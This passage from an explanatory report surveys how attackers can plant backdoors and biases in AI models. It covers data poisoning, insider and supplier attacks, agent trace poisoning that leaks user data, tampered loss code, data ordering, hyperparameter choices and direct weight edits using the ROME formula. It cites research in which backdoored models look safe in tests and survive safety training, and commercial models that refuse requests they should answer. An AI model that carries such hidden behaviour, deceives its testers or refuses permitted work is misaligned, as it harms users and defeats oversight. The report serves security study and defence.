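A case outside the laboratory would show whether all the steps can work together. The one that people cite comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (February 2025), a blog post by Marco Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator. Figueroa works on 0DIN, a programme that pays people for finding faults in generative AI. Pliny is the pseudonym of a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, prompts that get chatbots to ignore their safety rules.

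Pliny had put jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public GitHub repository. In January 2025, users found that DeepSeek's new reasoning model, R1, dropped its safety rules when a short request mentioned Pliny's work. According to the post, R1 did this without a live internet connection, so it must have learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training.

The post gives little support for that conclusion. The authors don't explain how they ruled out a web search or show that the repository was in the training data. They cite a post on X by Figueroa himself as confirmation.

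Training is a possible explanation. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on web pages and e-books, and that the data contained a lot of code and mathematics. That data could easily have included a public repository. But DeepSeek hasn't published it, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company's disclosure doesn't distinguish data it crawled itself from existing public datasets.

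The dates are unclear too. In a public forum post, *Knowledge / Training Cutoff of DeepSeek R1*, MengboZhou listed two conflicting dates for the end of the training data, December 2023 and July 2024, and asked which was right. If the earlier date is right, nothing published in 2024 could have been in the pretraining data.

Web search is the main alternative. Around the same time, Pliny claimed a similar jailbreak of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny's explanation that the model's search tool had fetched text Pliny had planted online months before. Vitaly Simonovich, a security researcher interviewed for the article, classified this as indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads while working. He added that it would become data poisoning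 if a model learned from the same repositories.

The request to R1 also told the model to do some research, which is at least as consistent with using a search tool as with answering from memory. However, MIT AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek V3* states that DeepSeek's chat app couldn't search the web, but that entry is about a different model, and companies often add and remove such features.

A third possibility is that R1 needed neither the repository nor a search, because a request to behave like a "liberated" model may work simply by describing the desired behaviour. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run the model offline and compare the original request with one that named an invented person instead of Pliny. If only Pliny's name worked, that would be good evidence that training was responsible. Figueroa and Pliny report no such comparison.

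Neither DeepSeek nor any independent group seems to have confirmed the training explanation, but the claim has spread. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, states as fact that Pliny backdoored R1 through its training data, citing only the blog post.

### No test beforehand and no way to take it back

Even if Pliny's text did end up in R1, Pliny could find out only by trying the finished model. Figueroa and Pliny describe a prediction of such an attack by Dominick Romano, who had estimated that planted data would take around six months to show up in new models. During that time, a poisoner can't test anything on the target model, which doesn't exist yet.

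If the company tests the new chatbot after release and it doesn't tend to bring up kettles, the company can't tell which step of the attack failed, even though each failure would need a different fix.

Only the developer can follow a document through the whole process. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to large training runs, at several rates, and check which remain at the end. This would measure most of the steps that outsiders have to guess at.

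An attacker who discovers a mistake can't correct it either. The kettle company can rewrite or delete its web pages, but that doesn't change the copies developers have already downloaded or the models already trained on them. It can plant better pages and wait for the next training run, but the old pages may still be in the data.

This lack of control is also a problem when the attack succeeds. If the company is later sold to a rival, or if journalists notice the chatbot's oddly enthusiastic answers, the company can't switch the behaviour off. Even the developer can't recall every copy of the model if it has published the weights.

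### When the effect is wider than the attacker intended

A poisoner chooses the training examples but does not control how the model generalizes from them. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions about birds with outdated species names. The model then began to behave in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and described the telegraph as a recent invention, although the training examples contained no instruction to do so.

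The researchers also produced what they call inductive backdoors. As Banerjee and Aarne explain, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the training data, because the model arrives at both by generalising. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told the model that it was the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film.

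An attacker who understood how models generalise could plant a behaviour without writing down any example of it, which would make the poison hard to find. But it is difficult to predict what a model will infer, even when the model is available for testing. An outsider who guesses wrong may give the model a whole personality instead of the single opinion they intended.

Misbehaviour tied to a trigger can also appear without it. For *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on 6,000 conversations that contained risky financial advice, always with a trigger in the system prompt. They asked the model questions unrelated to finance, both with the trigger and with five other system prompts. They concluded that ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough to confine misbehaviour to an arbitrary trigger. An extra term in the training objective did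 confine it, but someone who supplies only data can't add one.

Developers have similar trouble when no attacker is involved. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents commercial models from several companies that use learned behaviours in the wrong situations, for example by refusing a request they should answer. This happened even though the companies fully controlled the training and could run all the tests they wanted. The researchers deliberately searched for such failures, so their figures don't show how common the problem is in everyday use.

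Leakage makes an attack easier to detect. People may not notice for years that a chatbot praises one kettle company when asked about it, but they will notice if it steers every conversation towards kettles. Backdoors vary in how much they leak, and the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues hardly leaked at all. Gibberish triggered by a rare string may be easier to confine than an attitude or an opinion, because it has so little in common with anything else the model does.

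### "Spray and pray", and the case against it

Banerjee and Aarne compare an outsider's poisoning of pretraining data to a "spray and pray" operation. The attacker can't precisely control whether the poison survives filtering, is selected by the developer, or influences the model as intended. They also doubt that an outsider could give a model a lasting hidden loyalty this way, because that may require more exact changes to its behaviour.

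The description fits someone who publishes pages and waits, but an attacker can find out more in advance than it suggests. Many capable models are free to download, so a poisoner can fine-tune one on the planned poison to see what it learns. Poison that works on several unrelated models is more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen.

There is some evidence that poison does transfer in this way. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes fine-tuning data that biases a model in favor of a particular person, religion or country, even after the researchers removed every example that mentioned that target. The method worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini, Google's Gemma-3 and the open model OLMo. Zhang and colleagues' attacker didn't know the format of the final chatbot, and three of the four attacks still worked.

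An attacker can rehearse to learn whether a model is likely to pick up the behaviour from a given number of examples, whether the behaviour survives a typical round of fine-tuning, and roughly how far it spreads. Rehearsal can't show how many pages a company will collect or what its private filters will remove. Rehearsing fine-tuning is also much cheaper than rehearsing pretraining, which requires training a model from scratch.

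Attackers can also accept that most attempts may fail. A state that wants to influence some future model, and doesn't mind which one, can plant text for years at low cost and check each new release. The lack of control is a much bigger obstacle for an attacker who needs a specific behaviour in a specific model by a certain date.

### Suppliers and insiders

An attacker has more control with more direct access to the training data. Someone who sells training examples to a developer, or writes them under contract, doesn't depend on a crawler to collect them and knows exactly what they delivered and how much. An employee on the data team may also be able to read the filter's code and see which examples it keeps.

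Banerjee and Aarne expect poisoning to succeed more often at this stage, which they call post-training. Most of the data is private, so the attacker usually needs inside access, but an insider can study the filters before writing the poison. Some companies train models on the ratings users give to answers, so a group of outsiders could submit misleading ratings without inside access.

Researchers disagree about how carefully developers check this data. Banerjee and Aarne think it probably gets less scrutiny than web text, because companies expect strangers to poison the web and may underestimate the threat from their own staff. Zhang and colleagues say that private alignment data is often heavily curated and checked by hand, which makes attacking it less practical. Neither side gives figures, and practice probably varies between companies.

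Boisvert and colleagues compared three positions in the supply chain for AI agents from which an attacker could plant a backdoor. Developers often train an agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of another agent doing similar work. The backdoor made the trained agent send a user's private information to an outside server when it met the trigger. The team tested agents on customer-service tasks for a shop or an airline and on web-browsing tasks.

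In the first position, the attacker supplies some of the traces. In the second, the attacker publishes a base model with a backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. In the third, the attacker controls only a web page or an online tool. A stronger "teacher" agent accesses it while collecting traces, follows instructions hidden there and leaks the information. The developer then trains a smaller agent on that trace.

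| What the attacker poisons | Attack success rate, customer service | Attack success rate, web browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning traces | 97.1% with 100 poisoned traces | 99.1% with 454 poisoned examples |
| Base model, later fine-tuned on clean data | above 90% | 100% |
| Environment where the teacher collects traces | 100% with 200 poisoned traces | 91.7% with 1,242 poisoned examples |

The poisoned agents also did their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who checked only their performance would have seen nothing wrong.

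The second row depends on training control, since the attacker has to train the base model before publishing it. The model's backdoor was strong because poison made up a quarter or half of the data. In the customer-service tests, the developer then fine-tuned the model on at most 5,000 clean examples. Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor almost vanish after 100,000 clean examples, so the rates here may be high partly because so little clean training followed.

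The attacker in the third row does about as well as the supplier without ever touching the dataset, but the researchers set how often the teacher met the hidden instructions, at rates of 5% and 2.3%. An outsider can't set that rate and has to hope the teacher visits the right page often enough, so the result isn't a clear counterexample to the idea that attackers need to get closer. The experiment did include part of the filtering step, because the web-browsing traces had to pass two checks by other models, one that described what each trace was for and one that judged its quality.

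Unlike most poisoners, the environment attacker can also deliver the trigger, because it is hidden text on the attacker's own page and any agent that later visits the page will encounter it. Boisvert and colleagues checked whether this was just ordinary prompt injection by testing the hidden text before and after the poisoned training. The poisoned training raised the text's success rate on the smaller agent from 17% to 100% in customer service and from 41% to 91.7% in web browsing.

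Boisvert and colleagues screened the supplier's poisoned data with four general-purpose safety models, and none flagged more than 8% of the malicious examples. One model did much better against the poisoned environment, where it caught 69% of the malicious web examples without any false alarms, but more than 370 would have remained. The researchers regard that as enough for an attack, but this is somewhat uncertain, because in their tests with directly poisoned web data, 225 examples were the fewest that had any effect, and the near-perfect rate came with 454.

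Further training of the agent didn't help either. The team gave a poisoned customer-service agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. The attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent that leaks a customer's address and then finishes the order still gets its reward, so this kind of training doesn't discourage the leak.

The choice of behaviour and trigger still limited what the attacker could do. When the goal was to send the agent to the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would notice. A trigger made of random characters succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for a natural-language trigger with the same share of poisoned data.

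An attacker with closer access also faces risks that a stranger on the internet doesn't. A supplier is named in a contract, and an employee leaves records of which files they changed. Banerjee and Aarne note that an insider could face criminal prosecution, and they rate insider attacks as moderately likely. An employee who can change only the data still doesn't set the learning rate, decide how much clean training follows or choose which version of the model the company releases.

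## The model's builder as attacker: control of the training run

An attacker who runs a model's training can make decisions that a data supplier can't. In the kettle example, this attacker could be the company that builds the shopping chatbot, or one of its engineers who has a private arrangement with the kettle manufacturer.

A builder who runs the training avoids most of the uncertainty that an outside poisoner faces. The builder knows exactly how many poisoned examples the dataset contains and can poison any share of it, up to all of it. The builder can also change the training objective, measure the result and retrain if the attack falls short.

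The chance to start again is worth a lot. Suppose that one attempt in five produces a good backdoor (an invented number) and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is

> 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The builder can measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy of all ten models and publish the best one. A poisoner with the same odds has to wait for the developer's next training run before each new attempt.

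### A training objective with two parts

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. A builder who wants a backdoor can train on two losses at once:

> total loss = loss on ordinary data + λ × loss on triggered data

The desired outputs are the correct ones for ordinary data and the attacker's chosen ones for triggered data. The weight λ sets how much a mistake on triggered data counts. If λ is zero, training is normal. If it is very small, training may end before the model learns the backdoor. If it is very large, the model learns to praise the kettle company, but its accuracy on ordinary data (clean accuracy) falls.

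A poisoner also influences this balance, but only through the amount of poison. If a share p of the examples is poisoned and training averages the loss over all of them, then

> average loss = (1 − p) × loss on ordinary data + p × loss on triggered data

This is the builder's objective with λ = p/(1 − p), apart from a constant factor. λ is 1 when half the data is poisoned and about 0.05 when 5% is. For the 250 documents in the 13-billion-weight model, it was about 0.0000016. Such a small λ could work because the trigger was so rare in clean data that the two losses hardly conflicted.

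The conflict between the main task and the backdoor task grows when the trigger is common. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, point out that if many ordinary inputs contain the trigger, no model can be accurate on both tasks, because they require different outputs for the same input. One manufacturer's name would be rare enough in a general shopping chatbot, but the word "kettle" might be too common in a chatbot for a shop that sells mostly kettles.

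A builder can also add terms to the objective, such as the one that kept misbehaviour tied to its trigger in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*.

### Biasing a model on one topic

Most research on backdoors in language models assumes that the model's builder is the victim. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies a builder who is the attacker and wants to influence the model's users, perhaps for ideological reasons. The builder fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face, where others download it.

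The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, an older chat model from Meta, to be hostile or favourable towards one of three topics: abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They compared a word trigger, which was meant to produce the bias when a question about the topic also contained chosen words, with a topic trigger, which was meant to produce it for any question about the topic. The kettle company would want a topic trigger, since customers can't be expected to type a secret word.

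The researchers tested two methods with word triggers and three with topic triggers. For each, they made poisoned examples 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the fine-tuning data. They also tried appending the biased text to a normal answer, hoping this would make the bias harder to remove. This gave 240 combinations of topic, direction, method, poisoned share and answer format. The team scored the models for bias and general ability before and after two defences, in more than 1,000 evaluations.

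To measure bias, another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the rating was divided by 10. The original Llama model scored 0.13. The test of general ability was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, on which the original model scored 0.46.

The table gives the results for hostile backdoors without the joined answers, averaged over the three topics. The last three columns describe the models trained on 100% poison, after one of two defences, CROW or CleanGen.

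| Method | Trigger | Negativity, 5% poison | Negativity, 100% poison | Negativity after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Backdoor Attack | words | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| EmbedX | words | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Virtual Prompt Injection | topic | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | topic | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
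| Direct preference optimisation | topic | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, best shows what a builder gains from full control, because no outsider could supply a developer's entire fine-tuning dataset. Poisoning 5%, 33% or 50% of the data had almost no effect, but poisoning all of it raised negativity to 0.42. A version of Llama with 13 billion weights behaved similarly, with negativity rising from 0.15 at the lowest share to 0.44 at the highest.

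The share made no such difference to Virtual Prompt Injection, which was as strong at 5% as at 100%. It trained on biased answers written by GPT-4, while the other topic methods used answers from Llama itself, and Das and colleagues suspect that the better writing explains its lead. The difference in training data also complicates their conclusion that topic triggers are generally better than word triggers at making a model hostile. Averaged over all four shares, one of the three topic methods, supervised fine-tuning, did no better than the word triggers. The advantage therefore comes from the other two, and one of those, Virtual Prompt Injection, had better training data.

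Most of the altered models kept their general ability, scoring within 0.05 of the original on MMLU, and those made with Virtual Prompt Injection matched its score. The exception was direct preference optimisation, which produced the highest negativity of any combination, 0.61 on Joe Biden with 5% poison, but that model's MMLU score fell to 0.21. A builder would see this in testing and discard the model.

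The team measured bias only on triggered questions about the chosen topic, and MMLU's multiple-choice format can't reveal a hostile tone. A model trained only on hostile answers may have become unpleasant about everything, which users would notice quickly but these tests would not detect.

### Why praise was harder to instil than hostility

The attempts to make the model more favourable barely worked. The best score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the original model's, and direct preference optimisation made the answers slightly more negative on average.

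The simplest explanation is that the model's answers were already favourable, so there was little room to make them more so. Das and colleagues add that the favourable training text may have been harder to learn. Before poisoning, the model's perplexity was 7.24 on the favourable answers about Joe Biden and 5.39 on the hostile ones, which means the hostile text was easier to predict. The other two topics showed the same pattern, with smaller gaps.

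The rating scale may also be responsible. It ran from extreme hostility to no negativity at all, and the instructions put supportive answers at the bottom, so a mildly positive answer and a gushing one would get nearly the same score. Zhang et al. and Graf et al. measured preferences between rivals instead, and did shift models towards the rival they favoured. Since this experiment could hardly have detected praise, the kettle company shouldn't conclude from it that a model can't be trained to give praise.

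### What it cost to remove the bias

The team assumed a suspicious user who downloads the model and tries to remove any backdoor without knowing the trigger. They tested one defence that works on the model alone and one that relies on a second model.

CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal signals change smoothly from one layer to the next, because triggered inputs tend to cause irregular jumps. It removed most of the hostility that supervised fine-tuning and the Composite Backdoor Attack had introduced. It failed against Virtual Prompt Injection with 100% poison, and the answers became more hostile on all three topics.

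CROW also reduced the models' general ability. Across all the hostile backdoors, average MMLU scores after CROW ranged from 0.29 to 0.40, depending on the method, compared with 0.46 for the original clean model, which hadn't been through CROW. The defence might have damaged a clean model too, so it isn't certain how much of the loss comes from removing a backdoor.

CleanGen runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and replaces words to which the suspect model gives a suspiciously high probability. It brought average negativity back to 0.13 or 0.14 for every method, with almost no loss on MMLU. Das and colleagues estimate that it doubles the computation, since both models have to be in memory at once.

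The test strongly favoured CleanGen because the trusted model was the same Llama model that the attacker had started from. A user with a clean copy of that model could use it instead, unless the attacker's version offered some extra skill. The experiment didn't test whether CleanGen would preserve such skills. Someone who only uses a company's chatbot through a website can't run either defence.

### Backdoors that outlast safety training

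After a builder publishes a model, another developer may download it and train it further. The builder doesn't control that training, so the backdoor has to survive it.

The best-known early test was *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic in January 2024. The researchers took the builder's position and trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote safe code when its instructions mentioned one year and inserted security flaws when they mentioned the next.

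The researchers then applied standard safety training to the backdoored model. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, this taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

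The two-part objective suggests why this can happen. Safety training reduces the loss on the inputs the developer supplies. If none of them contains the trigger, the second part of the objective is missing, and little in the training changes the model's triggered behaviour. Training on inputs that only resemble the trigger can make the model better at telling them apart from the real one.

More recent results suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on the backdoor itself and on the training that follows. The agent that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned kept its backdoor through reinforcement learning on clean tasks, while Souly and colleagues nearly erased one from Llama with enough clean fine-tuning. CleanGen's success also shows that a defence designed for backdoors can suppress a bias even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. None of these experiments repeated the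 2024 one, so they don't contradict its result, but they do limit how far it generalises. The builder has an advantage because they can run a plausible round of later training on their own copy and see how much of the backdoor remains.

### An attacker who changes only the training code

Some attackers control only part of the training run. They can change how the model learns as well as what it learns from, which gives them more power than a data poisoner. They are still weaker than the builder, because they usually can't see the finished model, try again or decide what gets released.

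The attacker in *Blind Backdoors* alters only the code that calculates the loss. Much of the code in a typical training system comes from open-source projects and outside vendors, so this attacker might contribute to a library the developer uses. They know roughly what the model is for, but never see the training data, the run or the resulting model.

While the victim trains the model, the altered code makes triggered copies of ordinary training examples, gives them the attacker's labels, and adds the loss on these copies to the normal loss. The stored dataset stays clean, so a developer who inspects it will find nothing wrong. Unlike a data poisoner, the attacker doesn't have to get poisoned examples past a filter.

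The attacker still has to balance the two losses. A builder can try several values of λ, but the best value depends on the data and the model, which the code's author can't see. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore had the code recalculate the balance during training, based on how strongly each loss was changing the model's parameters. In a test on handwritten numbers with two backdoors, this gave 96.0% accuracy on the ordinary task, compared with 94.5% when the losses had fixed, equal weights. The backdoors worked more than 93% of the time with either method, so the balance mainly affected ordinary accuracy in this test.

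Their other results show how little an operator might notice:

- An image classifier trained from scratch on about 1.28 million pictures had an accuracy of 65.3% with or without the backdoor, which worked on 99% of triggered images.
- A model that judged whether film reviews were positive went from 91.4% accuracy to 91.3%. It labelled 98% of reviews that mentioned a certain director as positive, compared with 53% before.
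- A model that counted faces in photographs learned to identify four particular people when a trigger was present. It was right 62% of the time, and its accuracy at counting fell only from 87.3% to 86.9%.

The review classifier is close to what the kettle company wants, because anyone who writes about the director triggers the backdoor without knowing it. But the classifier was a small model that chose between two labels, while a chatbot has to write convincing praise.

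The victim might catch this attack by reading the malicious code, or by noticing that training is slower and uses more memory. At the time, however, the tests that came with three popular code libraries checked only the format of the loss, not its value.

One altered library can affect every developer who uses it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, describes code poisoning as reaching more victims than any other kind of backdoor attack. However, the attacker may never learn which models carry the backdoor.

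Code that arrives with a downloaded model creates a similar risk. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half require users to run such code. In their experiments, malicious code interfered with the victim's fine-tuning so that the model memorised secrets such as passwords for online services. The attacker could later query the deployed model to recover more than 98% of the targeted secrets exactly, but never saw the training run.

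### An attacker who changes only the order of the data

Training normally uses batches of examples in random order. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who controls the order of the examples but can't add or alter any. Such an attacker might have tampered with the storage system or the software that draws the random samples. The attack supports NIST's decision to list the random number generator under source code control in its taxonomy, because someone who controls the generator can control the order of the examples.

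The order matters because each batch acts on weights that earlier batches have already changed. If η is the learning rate, the total change over one pass through the data is approximately

> change in weights ≈ −η × (sum of all batches' gradients at the start) + η² × (terms that depend on the order)

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Only the second part depends on the order, and it is multiplied by η², so a higher learning rate η gives the order more influence.

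In these experiments, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, from about 90% to between 78% and 80%. It hardly changed accuracy on a text classification task. Moving individual examples between batches did far more damage. The models soon did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on the text task fell from 91% to as low as 57%.

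Ruined training is easy to notice, so a backdoor would be more useful to most attackers. To plant one, the attacker works out how a batch of pictures containing the trigger would change the weights, then looks for ordinary pictures that would change them in nearly the same way. Trained on these, the model learns to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data.

Although the paper often describes the method as reordering, the attacker also has to repeat some pictures and leave others out. The trigger was large, covering 30% of each picture. When the attacker could see the model's loss, the backdoor worked on 91% of triggered pictures (standard deviation 13 points across target labels). An attacker who couldn't see the model had to train a simpler stand-in on the same batches, and reached 68% (standard deviation 19 points). Ordinary poisoning with altered pictures reached more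 than 99%. With a weaker trigger, the first two figures dropped to 34% and 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

Shumailov and colleagues call the second attacker black-box because the attacker can't see the model. The attacker can still alter the training run, so the attack counts as training control in this report. The experiments used small classifiers and don't show that anyone could give a large language model a chosen opinion in this way.

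### An attacker who changes only the hyperparameters

Hyperparameters control how strongly and how often the model learns from each example, but not what the examples teach. An attacker who controls only these settings can damage a model, but can't give it a particular backdoor unless someone also supplies poisoned examples. The likely attacker is an insider who works with someone who can poison the data, or who can add a few poisoned examples themselves.

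In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) measured how much the settings affect poisoning, to help engineers find settings that resist backdoors without redesigning the training system. For each configuration, they estimated the share of training data an attacker must poison before the backdoor reaches about half its maximum success. They deliberately used an easy backdoor with a large trigger, so that realistic backdoors would need more poisoned data.

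They first searched for the settings that gave the highest accuracy, then for settings that balanced accuracy against resistance.

| Task | Poison needed, accurate settings | Poison needed, resistant settings | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.006% | 0.032% | 2.8 points |
| ImageNet pictures | 0.004% | 0.010% | 3.3 points |
| Smiling faces | 0.031% | 0.121% | 1.4 points |
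| Text comparison | 0.402% | 1.566% | 1.3 points |

For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose from 3 to 16. Four more realistic backdoors on the same data needed about three to four times as much poison under the resistant settings. Souly and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model when they lowered the learning rate.

Adding more resistance quickly reduces the model's accuracy. Making the easy backdoor about nine times harder to plant on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, and making it a hundred times harder lowered accuracy by more than 42 points.

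*Mithridates* didn't test a malicious insider, but its figures suggest that one could reduce the poison needed by a factor of roughly three to five by keeping the most accurate training settings and blocking a switch to more resistant ones. That would help a poisoner who can get only a few examples into the data. The insider may add little, though, because developers normally choose settings for accuracy anyway, and on CIFAR-10 those settings already let three pictures plant the easy backdoor.

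The settings that most affect accuracy also differ from those that most affect resistance. On CIFAR-10, the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) had by far the largest effect on accuracy. Resistance depended on several settings to a similar degree, including momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next step. An insider might therefore find a change that weakens resistance with little effect on accuracy, although the researchers didn't look for one.

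A developer can also have an honest reason to prefer the less resistant settings. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered the model's accuracy on cats. Settings that stop a model from learning a handful of poisoned examples also make it harder for the model to learn from any other small group of examples, so a developer who chooses less resistant settings to help an attack can look the same as one who wants the model to handle rare cases.

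## Editing weights without training

Some attackers leave training alone and change the finished model. The kettle company could download an open chatbot, overwrite some of its weights and persuade a shop to use the altered copy. If Δ stands for the changes, then

> edited weights = original weights + Δ

and the attacker chooses Δ directly.

The hard part is knowing which weights to change, because a large model has billions of them and the file contains no description of what each one does. Researchers have found two ways to choose them: find parts of the model that do very little and repurpose them, or treat part of the model as a store of facts and rewrite one entry.

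### Giving idle neurons a new job

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing the weights directly. Earlier attackers mostly relied on poisoned data or altered training code. Hong and colleagues pointed out that both are only ways to change the weights, so an attacker who can edit the weights needs neither. Their attacker might be a company that trains models for clients, or someone who alters a public model before others download it.

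An image classifier consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number, called its activation. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. After training, many neurons have little effect on the rest of the network, though they may still respond to some arbitrary pattern.

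The attacker finds these neurons by switching off neurons one at a time and checking whether the model still classifies about 100 sample images correctly. Among the neurons the model can do without, the attacker picks those that respond most differently when the trigger is in the picture, and changes the weights that feed them until the difference is large. Finally, the attacker strengthens the connection between these neurons and the label the attacker wants.

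Suppose a classifier scores a picture of a frog 8 for "frog" and 3 for "cat". The attacker has prepared a neuron whose activation is 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 4 on pictures with the trigger, and connects it to "cat" with a weight of 3. Without the trigger, the "cat" score rises by 0.3, from 3 to 3.3, and the model still answers "frog". With the trigger, the "cat" score rises by 12, from 3 to 15, and the model answers "cat".

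Hong and colleagues also showed that single neurons can act as the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". In principle, an attacker could combine these into any rule. In their experiments, the researchers built only the simplest rule, in which the trigger leads to one fixed label.

They tested four collections of images (handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 pictures and faces of public figures) on four kinds of network. Every backdoor they reported had an attack success rate of at least 96%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 3 percentage points. They left out some combinations of network and trigger, either because the trigger didn't suit the images or because neither handcrafting nor poisoning worked. For the CIFAR-10 pictures and the faces, the attacker also had to adjust the trigger to fit the network, which limited the choice of trigger.

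The attacker needed 50 to 250 sample images, and these didn't have to come from the training data. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 training examples to do about as well. The weight-editing attack took a few minutes for the simpler networks and about an hour for the most complex one.

### A layer as a memory

Direct edits to language models mostly use a method that began as research into how models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) set out to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle.

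The researchers ran the model on a sentence about the Space Needle and recorded its internal states. They then added noise to the words "Space Needle", which tended to make the model lose the answer, "Seattle". With the noise still in place, they restored the recorded states one place at a time. If this brought back "Seattle", the restored place was important for recalling the fact.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in the 15th layer, at the last word fragment of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each word fragment separately.

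The feed-forward part contains a matrix, W, which the team treated as a memory. It receives a list of numbers called a key, k, which represents the subject. Multiplying the two gives another list, the value Wk, which carries what the model remembers about that subject. To change the memory, an editor needs a new matrix W′ that gives a different value v for the same key, so that W′k = v, while disturbing the other memories as little as possible. The solution is

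> W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ
>
> u = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where

- W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one;
- k is the key for the subject, written as a column of numbers;
- v is the value that the editor wants the layer to return for k;
- Wk is the value it returns now, so v − Wk is the correction it needs;
- C summarises the keys that the layer normally handles. If K is a matrix with those keys as its columns, C = KKᵀ. The team estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text;
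- C⁻¹ is the inverse of C;
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, so (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number, and u times the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is a matrix of the same size as W.

Meng and colleagues called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing. "Rank one" means that every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row.

A tiny example shows the arithmetic. Let W and C both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns whatever it receives. Let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then Wk = (1, 0), the correction v − Wk is (−1, 1), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1, so u = (−1, 1). Adding u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to W gives

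> W′ = [ 0 0 ]
>
>   [ 1 1 ]

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as the editor wanted. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), so the other memory is intact.

The two keys in this example have nothing in common, which makes the edit look cleaner than it would be in a real model. For any other key x, the formula gives

> W′x = Wx + u × (C⁻¹k)ᵀx

so the disturbance depends on how much x overlaps with k. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps partly, and its value changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). In a real model, the keys for two similar subjects will usually overlap to some degree, and an edit to one may affect the other.

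The matrix C limits the damage by steering the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily. For example, if k = (1, 1) and C is the identity, the key (1, 0) receives half of the correction. If ordinary keys mostly lie along the first direction, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the same key receives only a fifth. The share received by the rarely used key (0, 1) rises from a half to four fifths.

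The editor still has to find v, the value that will make the model give the new answer. ROME finds v by gradient descent, which is also used in training, but it adjusts only this one list of numbers and keeps the weights fixed during the search. It also penalises values that change how the model represents the subject in general. Once it has found v, ROME changes the weights in a single calculation, which is why it counts as an edit.

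### The precision a poisoner lacks

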